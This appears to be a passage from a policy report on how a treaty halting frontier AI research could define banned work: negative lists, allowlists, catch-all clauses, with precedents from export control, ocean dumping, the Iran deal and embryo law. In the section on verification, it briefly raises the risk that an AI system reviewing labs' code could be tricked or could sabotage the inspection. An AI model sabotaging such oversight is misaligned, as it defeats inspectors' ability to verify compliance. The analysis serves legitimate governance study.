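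Wolf also argues that AI is especially hard to list. Engineers can take a missile apart and list the components, software and know-how it needs. Doing the same for AI is "massively harder", because much of AI is know-how that people around the world share every day and apply with widely available tools. Officials must also know what harm the list is meant to prevent, and Wolf points out that nobody had defined "national security" for this purpose. Without a definition, no one could tell whether the Bureau was moving too slowly or too fast.

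Wolf had a stake in the argument because he created the temporary listing procedure in 2012, but the record partly supports it. In June 2020 the Bureau listed 24 items connected with chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and laboratory equipment, all with fairly definite descriptions. Officials found chips easier to specify than AI methods. Cremean reports that the Bureau issued few direct controls on AI software and concentrated on hardware, including the advanced chips it restricted in October 2022.

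Some of the delay arose because the Act did not define "emerging" or "foundational". According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau found that sorting technologies into these two groups had sometimes held up controls. It now calls them all "Section 1758" technologies, after the provision in the Act. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), the Bureau sent a further rule under that provision to the White House budget office in June 2026, almost eight years after Congress passed the Act.

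The Act required officials to consider whether each control would hold back American technology, which favours short and narrow entries. Governments that had agreed to halt superintelligence would presumably care less about that. But they would have the worse difficulty of listing fundamental research, which the Bureau excluded from the start.

Wolf also writes that if a government announces early what it plans to control, companies may move the work abroad before the rule takes effect. A ban on listed research would have a similar problem, because researchers who learned that their technique was being considered for listing could rush to publish it while that was still legal.

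### What an inspector can check besides the label

Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a research ban includes several that do not depend on what researchers call their work. One is to have an AI system review all the code, along with experiment logs and research documents, at organisations likely to do forbidden research. A program that trains one model across several data centres has to send information between them, whatever the project is called, and a competent reviewer should notice this. The system could report only apparent violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets.

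Scher sees two difficulties with automated review. Inspectors would need to know that the review happens every time it should. They would also need to know that the reviewing system is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection.

Records are more useful for detecting a false stated purpose. Scher suggests that organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of what their chips were doing, and hand over a selection on request. The records of a real hospital project should show medical work, such as discussions of patients' notes and tests on medical questions. A cryptographically signed record of the code would make it hard to invent such a history later. Scher considers records weaker evidence than auditors stationed inside the organisation, but easier to introduce and probably easier to accept.

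Researchers could also register their plans in advance. If someone then did forbidden work, either an official had misclassified the plan or the researcher had avoided registering, which is a clear violation in itself. Registration would therefore make it harder to claim an honest mistake. Scher acknowledges that it does not help much with research whose consequences nobody can foresee.

Inspectors have another chance to catch a discovery when someone applies it at scale. Scher proposes that they review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for new methods relevant to frontier AI. This could expose a changed technique, or one assembled from harmless parts. Under a negative list, however, an inspector who finds an unlisted method has no grounds to stop the run. The check is much stronger alongside a rule like Article IV of the draft treaty, which allows only approved techniques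 in large runs.

All these checks require the inspector to know where the work is happening, and much of it can be done on very little hardware. For each of the 36 innovations, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough information. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations, and the draft treaty leaves clusters up to twice that size unmonitored. The experiments behind the transformer ran on a single machine that, by Barnett's figures, was less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

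Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because the researchers only had to show that a faster calculation worked. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s. Inspectors would miss such work if they counted only operations, but might find it by watching for large clusters.

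Barnett's estimates understate the hardware used, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. But researchers who were short of chips would probably use them more carefully and look for ideas that need fewer. The study also leaves out closed models and everything developers do after pre-training. Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would find that much easier to spot, though innovations that need less hardware could remain hidden.

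To detect hidden projects on small clusters, Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more than technical checks. But a whistleblower has to recognise a violation, and a colleague working on an unlisted technique would not be committing one.

### The case for a list

A negative list gives researchers fair notice. If its entries are well written, they can check before starting a project whether it would be a crime, which matters when the penalty may be years in prison. Cremean writes that lists also simplify exports by identifying risky technologies beforehand, although no list can anticipate every harmful use. Somewhat vague wording may still survive a legal challenge. Cremean cites a 2004 decision in which an American appeals court held that "specially designed", the phrase the Bureau later used for the geospatial software, was not unconstitutionally vague.

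Lists can also be narrow. An entry on training across several data centres would affect a small group of specialists and leave medical imaging, weather forecasting and most of academic AI alone. Researchers outside the listed areas would not need a lawyer or a permit. Regulators would have fewer projects to examine and could focus more on the organisations most able to do the forbidden work.

States may also find a list easier to agree on. One of the Wassenaar Arrangement's tests for choosing civilian goods to control is whether members can write a "clear and objective specification" of the item. Governments can negotiate such entries one at a time and check what each would cost their own industries. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran likewise named particular activities that could help in designing a bomb. Wolf adds that American allies base their export laws largely on shared lists and have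 much less power than the United States to control unlisted goods.

Requiring consensus to change the list reassures states when they join, but it can slow every later addition. A state whose laboratories lead in a new technique has the most to lose if that technique is listed, and in a consensus body like the Wassenaar Arrangement it could block the entry. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by giving only a few governments a say over changes, but the governments left out would then have less reason to sign.

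## Permitting only listed research areas

Under an allowlist, a slow regulator delays harmless work instead of letting dangerous work through. The rule applies only to projects in the field that the list governs. A project in that field is lawful only if it fits an entry on the list, and otherwise it has to wait for approval. Britain's ban on all psychoactive substances, which exempts alcohol and caffeine among others, has the same structure.

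The invented allowlist used earlier permits AI research only on medical imaging, weather forecasting and detecting faults in existing models. A hospital team with a new way to outline tumours on scans can start work without applying, but a team that wants to predict crop yields has to apply first. The regulator could approve only that team's project, or it could add crop forecasting to the list, which would open the subject to everyone, including people with other plans for it.

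A laboratory can get around an allowlist by fitting work the list was meant to exclude into a broad permitted category. For example, it could develop a general-purpose optimiser on X-ray images and truthfully call the project medical imaging. Narrower categories make this harder, but they also require more researchers who aren't trying to evade the ban to seek the regulator's approval.

The other way is to argue that the work lies outside the field, for instance that the optimiser is numerical analysis and not AI research. Some definitions make such arguments easier. Scher and colleagues' definition of the methods used to create frontier models, for example, excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts. If an allowlist used that definition to set its scope, a company could work for years on making an existing model more capable through prompting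 without needing permission.

### Dumping at sea

The law on ocean dumping has used both kinds of list. The London Convention of 1972 governs the dumping of waste at sea from ships, aircraft and platforms. The American ocean agency NOAA's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* gives its text with later amendments. States must prohibit the dumping of anything in Annex I, which includes mercury, cadmium, crude oil and radioactive waste. Waste in Annex II, such as scrap metal or material with significant amounts of arsenic or lead, needs a special permit. All other waste needs only a general permit, which officials must still grant in advance. The convention therefore combines a negative list with a light permission requirement for unlisted waste.

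Most of the bans in Annex I do not apply to sewage sludge and dredged mud that contain the listed poisons only as "trace contaminants". Most also exclude substances that the sea quickly makes harmless, provided that they do not taint seafood or endanger health.

A later entry almost reversed the design. From 1 January 1996, Annex I prohibited the dumping of industrial waste, meaning any waste from manufacturing or processing. The entry exempted dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste, ships and platforms, clean rock and similar geological material, and clean organic material of natural origin. The ban was so broad that a company had more reason to check the exceptions than the list of prohibited materials.

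The parties completed the change in a new treaty, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016) reproduces. Article 4 requires states to prohibit the dumping of "any wastes or other matter" except seven categories. Six of these closely match the exceptions to the ban on industrial waste. The seventh covers bulky items such as iron and concrete from places with no other practical way to dispose of them, such as small islands. The International Maritime Organization, which oversees both treaties, calls this "reverse list" a "major change of approach" in its *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*.

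The parties switched to prevent harm without waiting for proof of it. The protocol's preamble mentions an "evolution towards approaches based on precaution and prevention". Article 3 requires preventive measures when there is reason to think that waste is likely to cause harm, even if the evidence of cause and effect is inconclusive. Under the 1972 convention, scientists had to build a case against a new chemical before the parties would ban it, whereas the protocol requires anyone who wants to dump something to show why it should be allowed. If an applicant describes the waste too poorly for officials to assess, it may not be dumped.

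Being on the list does not guarantee a permit. Officials must refuse one if someone could reuse, recycle or treat the waste without undue risk or disproportionate cost. Each state also keeps an "Action List" that sets upper limits for toxic substances. Dredged material is a permitted category, but dredged mud that exceeds the mercury limit may not go into the sea unless special handling makes it acceptable.

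The Action List is a good defence against sheltering because it depends on what the waste contains. An AI regulator would need a comparable measurement. For example, officials could check whether an optimiser developed for X-rays also reduced the compute needed to train a small language model. Such a test would miss methods that help only in large training runs.

The reverse list proved easy to extend. In 2006 the parties amended it to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, they adopted the amendment on 2 November and it took effect 100 days later, on 10 February 2007. The list is in an annex, and changes to that annex can take effect before most of the parties have ratified them.

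Changes to the articles of the protocol are much slower, because two-thirds of the parties have to accept them. Article 6 forbids the export of waste for dumping, which also stopped countries from sending carbon dioxide abroad for storage. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to permit this, but by November 2025 only 15 of the 37 states needed had accepted it (Dixon, 2025, *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*). Twelve were using a 2019 workaround that lets willing states apply the amendment provisionally. The drafters of an AI treaty would have good reason to put their allowlist in an annex too, so that the parties could approve harmless subjects more quickly.

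Fewer states have joined the stricter protocol, which took almost ten years to enter into force. IMO's *LC 46 LP 19* counted 55 parties to it in 2024, compared with 87 for the convention. The convention is 24 years older, so the reverse list may explain only part of the difference.

### Why the rule on marine geoengineering went back to listing bans

The protocol bans "dumping", which means deliberate disposal and does not include placing matter in the sea "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", provided that this is not contrary to the aims of the treaty. Ocean fertilisation, then a new technology, may therefore not count as dumping, because a company that scatters iron over the ocean does so to feed plankton, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to do this commercially near the Galápagos Islands. The parties to both treaties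 responded in 2008 with a resolution that they should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*.

The parties to the 1996 Protocol tried to make the rule binding in 2013. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2014) defines marine geoengineering broadly, as a deliberate intervention to manipulate natural processes in the sea that has the potential to cause harm. But the new Article 6bis forbids only the activities listed in a new Annex 4. The annex has a single entry, ocean fertilisation, which officials may still permit as research. The treaty text therefore makes Annex 4 a negative list with an exception for research, and Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) reads it the same way, although IMO calls it a "positive list" of permitted methods.

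The parties probably went back to listing because they could not define the wider field well enough to ban all of it. Disposal is fairly easy to recognise, but people place things in the sea for countless other reasons, such as laying cables and pipelines or deploying scientific instruments. The definition of geoengineering also depends on whether an intervention could do harm, and nobody could say whether untried techniques could. A scientific review in 2019 examined 27 proposed techniques, of which researchers had studied only ocean fertilisation in the open sea.

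The choice left the usual gap of a negative list, and the parties are considering several unlisted techniques, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater, sinking seaweed and making the ocean's surface more reflective. Dixon describes widespread concern about the many private projects that hope to earn carbon credits and may not have permits. Only nine states had accepted the 2013 amendment by November 2025, and OSPAR (2026), the body that protects the north-east Atlantic, still counted nine the following year. The parties have debated whether they can add techniques to an amendment that is not yet in force.

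The amendment contains a careful test for telling real research from a commercial project presented as research. The work must answer a scientific question and go through peer review. Its organisers must not profit directly from the experiment, and they must commit to publishing the results. The first two conditions could also be used in an AI halt, but the publication requirement would hardly suit one, because publishing a better training method spreads it.

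### The two research lists in the Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal Iran reached with six world powers in 2015, restricted research with an allowlist in one part and a negative list in another. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Section G of the deal's first annex limited Iran's enrichment research with uranium to four types of centrifuge, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, for ten years. Iran could test a slightly longer list of types mechanically, without uranium. It could build or test only the gas centrifuges that the deal specified.

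Iranian researchers could still model new designs on computers, including at universities, but they needed approval from the Joint Commission, a body made up of the deal's participants, before building a prototype for mechanical tests. The negotiators thus required approval at the point where a design would become a machine that inspectors could see. AI research has no such point, because a few chips may be enough to develop a method well before there is anything to inspect.

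Section T took the opposite approach to weapon design. It listed four kinds of activity that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device:

- computer models that simulate such a device
- systems that detonate explosives at many points at once
- diagnostic equipment for explosions, such as streak cameras and flash X-ray cameras
- neutron sources driven by explosives

The middle two entries covered only equipment suitable for a nuclear device, and the Joint Commission could approve them case by case for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. The other two had no such exception, presumably because the negotiators saw little innocent use for them.

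The negotiators knew enough about centrifuges to write an allowlist, because Iran's declared programme had a small number of models, each with a name and a known design. Weapon design draws on explosives, electronics, metallurgy and computing. An allowlist covering those fields would have had to include most of the physics and engineering done at Iranian universities, so the negotiators instead banned the few activities that worried them most.

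Inspectors found the negative list harder to check. Yukiya Amano, who then led the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2017 that the agency's tools for verifying Section T were limited. Iran had promised declarations or access for inspectors in other parts of the deal, but not in Section T. The lists were also tested only briefly. They took effect in January 2016, the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran announced in September 2019 that it would stop observing the limits on research.

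### What counts as an embryo

British law uses an allowlist for research on human embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, it is a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. At first, the Authority could license research for only five purposes, which concerned infertility, congenital disease, miscarriage, contraception and the detection of genetic abnormalities before implantation. In 2001, ministers added three more with Parliament's approval, including research into serious diseases.

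One of the newer purposes is to increase knowledge about the development of embryos. Researchers could claim that almost any experiment on an embryo does this, so the category is an obvious one to cite for work that fits no other purpose. Other conditions limit what it allows. Each project needs its own licence, and the Authority must be satisfied that the research needs to use embryos. No licence may allow anyone to keep an embryo for more than fourteen days, whatever the purpose. A cap on training compute could set a similar limit in an AI allowlist, because it would apply to every project regardless of its permitted category.

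The harder dispute was over what the Act covered. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". A few years later scientists cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult cell and stimulating the egg to develop. If someone did this with human cells, the result might not be an "embryo" under the Act, in which case the Act would not restrict it at all.

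Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, a group that opposed research on embryos, took that argument to court. The group did not want unregulated cloning, but a victory would have forced Parliament to reopen the subject. The High Court agreed with Quintavalle on 15 November 2001. Parliament reacted within three weeks by making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously sided with the government in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*.

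Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that Parliament had wanted in 1990 to regulate live human embryos created outside the body, and that it mentioned fertilisation because nobody then knew of another way to make one. An embryo produced by cloning was much the same kind of organism, and he could see no reason why Parliament would have wanted to leave it unregulated. Quintavalle also argued, as a fallback, that the Act outlawed cloning altogether because it specifically banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The Lords rejected this because cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg, which is not yet an embryo.

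The two arguments show that judges may treat a scope term and a listed ban differently. The Lords stretched the word "embryo" to cover a technique that Parliament had never considered, but they read the specific ban on replacing nuclei literally. An AI regulator would be unwise to count on a similarly broad reading if a laboratory claimed that a new kind of learning system was not "artificial intelligence". The High Court had read the definition of "embryo" as excluding the technique, and the correct answer remained in doubt for sixteen months. Judges may also be less willing to stretch a definition when a defendant faces prison.

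Parliament fixed the wording in 2008. The Act now refers simply to a live human embryo, and also covers an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo".

Embryo models have since reopened the question. These are clusters of stem cells that arrange themselves into structures resembling an early embryo. They do not start from an egg, so the words Parliament added about eggs do not cover them. A court could still follow the reasoning in Quintavalle and find that a sufficiently complete model is a live human embryo. But no one can run the most direct test, placing a model in a womb to see whether it develops.

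British researchers have treated embryo models as outside the licensing system. In July 2024 a group convened by the University of Cambridge and the charity Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice for them. As the models improve, one may come to legally count as an embryo without any single experiment marking the change. A definition of AI based on resemblance to today's systems would have the same difficulty with a new approach that gradually became similar to them.

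### Waiting for approval

The United States applies an allowlist to information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Officials can therefore restrict a discovery without having foreseen it, which would be useful in a halt on AI research. It is less certain whether the rule can bind private citizens in this way. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb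 works, which its author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeal court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

With any default of this kind, people have to wait for officials, and the wait can become very long. Suppose researchers submit *A* applications a year and officials can decide *C*. If *A* is larger than *C*, the queue after *t* years contains (*A* − *C*) × *t* applications. If officials take them in order, someone who joins the queue then waits (*A* − *C*) × *t* / *C* years.

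NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025, according to its programme chairs. If each paper represents one project, and 10% of the projects fall within the field but fit no entry on the allowlist, the regulator would receive about 2,158 applications a year. If it can decide 1,000 a year, the queue would grow by 1,158 a year. After three years the queue would hold 3,474 applications, and a new applicant would wait about three and a half years for an answer, by which time most ideas in machine learning would be out of date.

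The result depends heavily on the share of projects that need approval. At 4.6%, the regulator would just keep up. At 50%, it would receive about 10,800 applications a year, and after one year a new applicant would have to wait nearly ten years. The drafter controls this share by deciding how broadly to define the field and the permitted categories.

The number of NeurIPS papers may be far too low an estimate of the number of applications, because NeurIPS is only one conference and many projects never produce a paper. The field has also been growing. NeurIPS received 15,671 papers in 2024, and if applications kept rising at that rate of 38% a year, the queue after three years would hold about 6,200 instead of 3,474. A halt might reverse the growth, and a fall as steep as the one Scher guesses at for frontier research would leave no queue if it applied to everyone. But the people who give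 up would mostly be those doing the forbidden work, and many of the applications would come from people with harmless projects.

A legal deadline could shorten the wait. If applications were automatically approved after, say, ninety days without an answer, no applicant would wait longer than that, but the projects that officials found hardest to judge would be the most likely to go ahead without a decision. If unanswered applications were automatically refused instead, the official backlog would clear, but the researchers would be no better off.

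The regulator could also approve work in groups. In the draft treaty, the technical body could authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would let it presume approval for such work, and even allow some training runs above the treaty's ceiling under supervision. Broad carve-outs would save much paperwork. They would also be the best place in the treaty to hide banned research, since a laboratory that passed off a general method as medical technology might get more compute than anyone else.

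### The case for stopping new methods

In most fields, the main objection to an allowlist is that it blocks inventions nobody foresaw. Supporters of a halt can answer that they want this effect, because they fear that someone will find a more efficient route to superintelligence, and a regulator cannot put an undiscovered route on a negative list. For example, no negative list would have included the transformer before its inventors described it, but an allowlist for model designs would have required them to get permission before working on it.

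The answer is persuasive about new training methods for general-purpose models, but much weaker about the rest of a broad field, where new methods also include ways to forecast floods or to detect that a model is deceiving its users. Safety researchers in particular would need to invent many new methods during a halt. If their proposals have to wait in the same queue as everyone else's, the halt will delay the safety research that is supposed to allow it to end.

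An allowlist is also easier to justify for ocean dumping than for AI research because dumping is worth so little. The 1996 protocol requires applicants to consider reuse, recycling and treatment before dumping anything at sea, and a factory that has to pay for disposal on land loses money but can usually keep operating. A medical researcher waiting for a method to be approved may have no substitute for it.

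Asking for permission creates a security risk, because a laboratory has to explain its new method in enough detail for officials to judge it. The regulator would gradually collect a file of the most promising unpublished ideas in AI, which rival companies and foreign intelligence services would be eager to read. A negative list creates no such file unless the regulator also asks researchers to register their plans.

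These burdens are smaller if the allowlist governs a narrow field. An allowlist that covers only large training runs, like the one in Article IV of the draft treaty, would produce far fewer applications than one for AI research in general. Most would come from organisations that already have lawyers and inspectors on site. Flood forecasters with modest computers would never have to apply. The small experiments in which people invent training methods would also be outside the field.

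## How catch-all clauses work in export control

Export-control law has relied on catch-all clauses for more than thirty years. They cover goods, software and technical knowledge that are not on any control list but could help someone build a weapon. For example, an American company can sell an ordinary vacuum pump to a dairy in Brazil without a licence, but it needs one if it knows a buyer will use the pump to enrich uranium.

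Governments introduced catch-all clauses around 1990, after learning that their own companies had supplied foreign weapons programmes. German firms had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and Iraq had bought machine tools, chemicals and electronics from many Western countries. Some of the goods needed no licence because they had everyday uses or fell just short of a listed specification. In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It extended American controls to unlisted goods if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that they would help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. Germany tightened its law at about the same time, and the European Union adopted a common catch-all clause in 1994.

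### From an unlisted item to a licence

The American clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. An exporter first checks whether the control list requires a licence for the item and its destination. If it does not, Part 744 may still require one because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the item. Most of the clauses on weapons of mass destruction cover every item under American export law, including American goods already abroad and some foreign goods made with American technology. According to *EAR Part 744*, by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at BIS, the clause on military users covers only certain types of item for China, such as lasers, cameras and some machine tools, so it is partly a list. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item under American export law.

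The exporter then compares the buyer's plans with the forbidden uses. The nuclear clause in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) covers work on nuclear explosives, including research, and facilities for tasks such as separating isotopes. It applies everywhere except in 22 friendly countries, and it includes items that the buyer would use only "indirectly". A pump for a factory that makes centrifuge parts could therefore need a licence, even if the pump never handled uranium.

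The nuclear clause applies only if the exporter knows about a forbidden use or BIS tells the exporter to get a licence. An exporter who knows needs a licence even if BIS has sent no notice. BIS can send a notice, known as an "is informed" letter, when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a forbidden use. If a senior official gives the notice orally, BIS must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that receives a notice while its goods are in transit has to halt the transaction until it has a licence.

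BIS can issue these letters quickly. In August 2022 it used them to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, citing the risk of military use. The control list did not yet require a licence for those sales, but six weeks later BIS published a general rule that added such chips to the list. The letters thus restricted sales during the period when a negative list normally lags behind the technology, although a letter to one company does not bind its competitors.

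The missile clause also requires a licence in some cases where the exporter cannot determine how dangerous a use is. This requirement covers about twenty countries and territories of concern, including China, Israel and Saudi Arabia. If an exporter knows that a customer in one of them will use an item in a drone, but cannot determine the drone's range or whether it will carry a weapon of mass destruction, the exporter needs a licence. Under the nuclear clause, by contrast, an exporter who has no sign of a forbidden use may go ahead.

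Once a clause applies, the exporter has to ask for a licence and wait for a decision. For nuclear cases, BIS considers, among other things, whether the item suits the buyer's stated use, whether the buyer has a history of illegal purchases, and what intelligence agencies know about the country. Officials must refuse a missile-related export if it would make a "material contribution" to the spread of missiles. How officials review applications can matter as much as what triggers the clause. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips sent to China, so exporters still needed a licence but had a much better chance of getting one.

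### What an exporter has to know

In American export law, knowledge of a fact includes "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true or will become true. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, this test has been in the export rules since 1996 and in American law on foreign bribery since 1988. In both areas, companies can act through intermediaries, which gives them the same reason not to ask questions.

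In the export definition, "reason to know" means the same as "know". The definition depends on what the exporter was aware of or chose to avoid, so it does not clearly cover a careless exporter who missed something a sensible person would have noticed, although the phrase might in everyday English. Part 744 now mostly uses just "know", and according to a footnote, the shorter wording did not reduce anyone's responsibilities.

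Under BIS guidance on this standard, an exporter who sees nothing suspicious may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate, but a "red flag" creates a duty to ask. The guidance gives 19 examples of red flags, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who refuses routine installation. One is aimed at false labels and applies when a customer denies that equipment is for making advanced chips, although it has hardly any other use.

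If the answers explain the red flag, the exporter may proceed. Otherwise the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. Companies may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning how they plan to use a product. BIS normally treats a policy of avoiding unwelcome information as a reason for a heavier penalty.

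BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to clarify the standard by asking what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would conclude, and by replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". Read literally, the second change would lower the threshold to anything above 50%. BIS said that companies already treated the two phrases as equivalent, and that a company with real grounds for concern would apply for a licence or give up the sale under either wording.

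The same proposal offered a safe harbour. An exporter could screen the parties to a deal, resolve any red flags and report them to BIS before shipping. If BIS agreed that the flags were resolved, it would not later punish the exporter over them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days, but silence would not count as agreement. The protection would not cover anyone who had actual knowledge of a forbidden use or withheld facts. After reading the public comments, BIS withdrew the whole proposal in a 2006 notice of the same title, so an exporter who investigates a red flag and decides it is harmless still bears the risk of being wrong.

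### Support by Americans

A separate clause, section 744.6, applies to people instead of goods. It covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. They need a licence to support work on weapons of mass destruction or to support certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. According to Tongele and colleagues, support includes consulting and arranging sales of foreign goods. An American engineer who advises a foreign missile programme may therefore need a licence even if no American product is involved.

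BIS can also issue notices under this clause. In October 2022 it announced that Americans needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. This clause comes closer to a rule on research than any other in Part 744, because it restricts what people do with their expertise.

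### Europe, Japan and China

The European Union leaves more of the decision to the state than the United States does. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the national authority has informed the exporter that the item is or may be intended for one of three uses: weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who is "aware" of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. In the United States, an exporter who knows of a restricted use needs a licence without waiting for the government to decide.

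In its 2024 guidelines on a neighbouring clause covering surveillance technology, the European Commission interprets "aware" as positive knowledge, not the possibility of misuse. On that reading, the European test is narrower than the American one. But Article 4 lets each member state extend its clause to exporters who have "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. Two companies with the same doubts about the same customer may therefore have different duties, depending on the member state they are in.

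Japan judges what an exporter knows mostly from documents. An exporter needs a licence if the contract, other documents it has obtained, or a message from the buyer shows that an unlisted item will help develop weapons of mass destruction. A second test is whether the end user has worked on such weapons, and the economy ministry publishes a list of foreign organisations of concern. The ministry can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence. Since October 2025 Japan has applied similar tests to selected unlisted goods that might go into conventional weapons. Rules based on documents are easier to follow than a rule based on awareness of a high probability of forbidden use, but a careful buyer can keep that use out of the documents.

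China's clause is the broadest of the four. Article 12 of its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires a licence when an exporter knows or should know, or has learned from the authorities, that an unlisted item may pose certain risks. These include use in weapons of mass destruction, use in terrorism, and any danger to "national security and interests". "Should know" covers careless exporters whom the American definition may miss, and "interests" could cover almost any valuable technology. Under the same article, exporters who cannot tell whether an item falls under the law may ask the authorities, who must reply promptly. In January 2026 China went further against Japan by banning exports of listed dual-use goods for any use that would strengthen the Japanese military.

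### The AI model-weight rule and what replaced it

The United States has tried both a list and a catch-all clause on AI. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) added the weights of some advanced models to the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

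The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless those weights were already public. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also left out closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open ones. The entry would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

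The drafters closed some obvious routes around the entry. The rule text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that the rule covered models trained abroad on American chips, and that such a model stayed under control even if someone trained it further or stored its weights in a more compact form. The rule also added a red flag for cloud computing companies. A company helping to train a listed model was supposed to ask customers from most foreign countries whether they planned to export the weights.

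Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In a policy statement issued the same day, BIS (2025) explained how the existing catch-all clauses might apply to training AI models for companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. It described three activities that may need a licence:

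- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else who will train models for such a company
- putting chips that are already abroad to this use, or passing them on for it
- supporting the training as an American, for instance through a contract or a job

In each case the exporter or American must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company that sells chips to a Malaysian data centre would have to know both that the data centre will train a model for a Chinese firm and that the model will go to a forbidden use. The use is much harder to know for a general-purpose model than for a pump in an enrichment plant, because even the developer may not yet know who will use the model.

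BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its Entity List even if they had broken no American rule. Organisations on this public list can receive some or all American goods only under licence. The statement was not itself a regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out, but an exporter could hardly ignore it.

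The January rule stayed in force on paper. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee in June 2025 that this was "really scary" and said, "Either fix it or don't." Laird would have advised companies to follow the published rule. BIS did not respond to a request for comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

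In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a rule that would have rescinded parts of the old one, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the January rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce that rule was a rule too, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only announcing the first step of a longer process and how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected this because the order to enforcement staff was already final.

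The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule kept a few parts of the old one but deleted entry 4E091, which covered model weights. The entry had been on the control list for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

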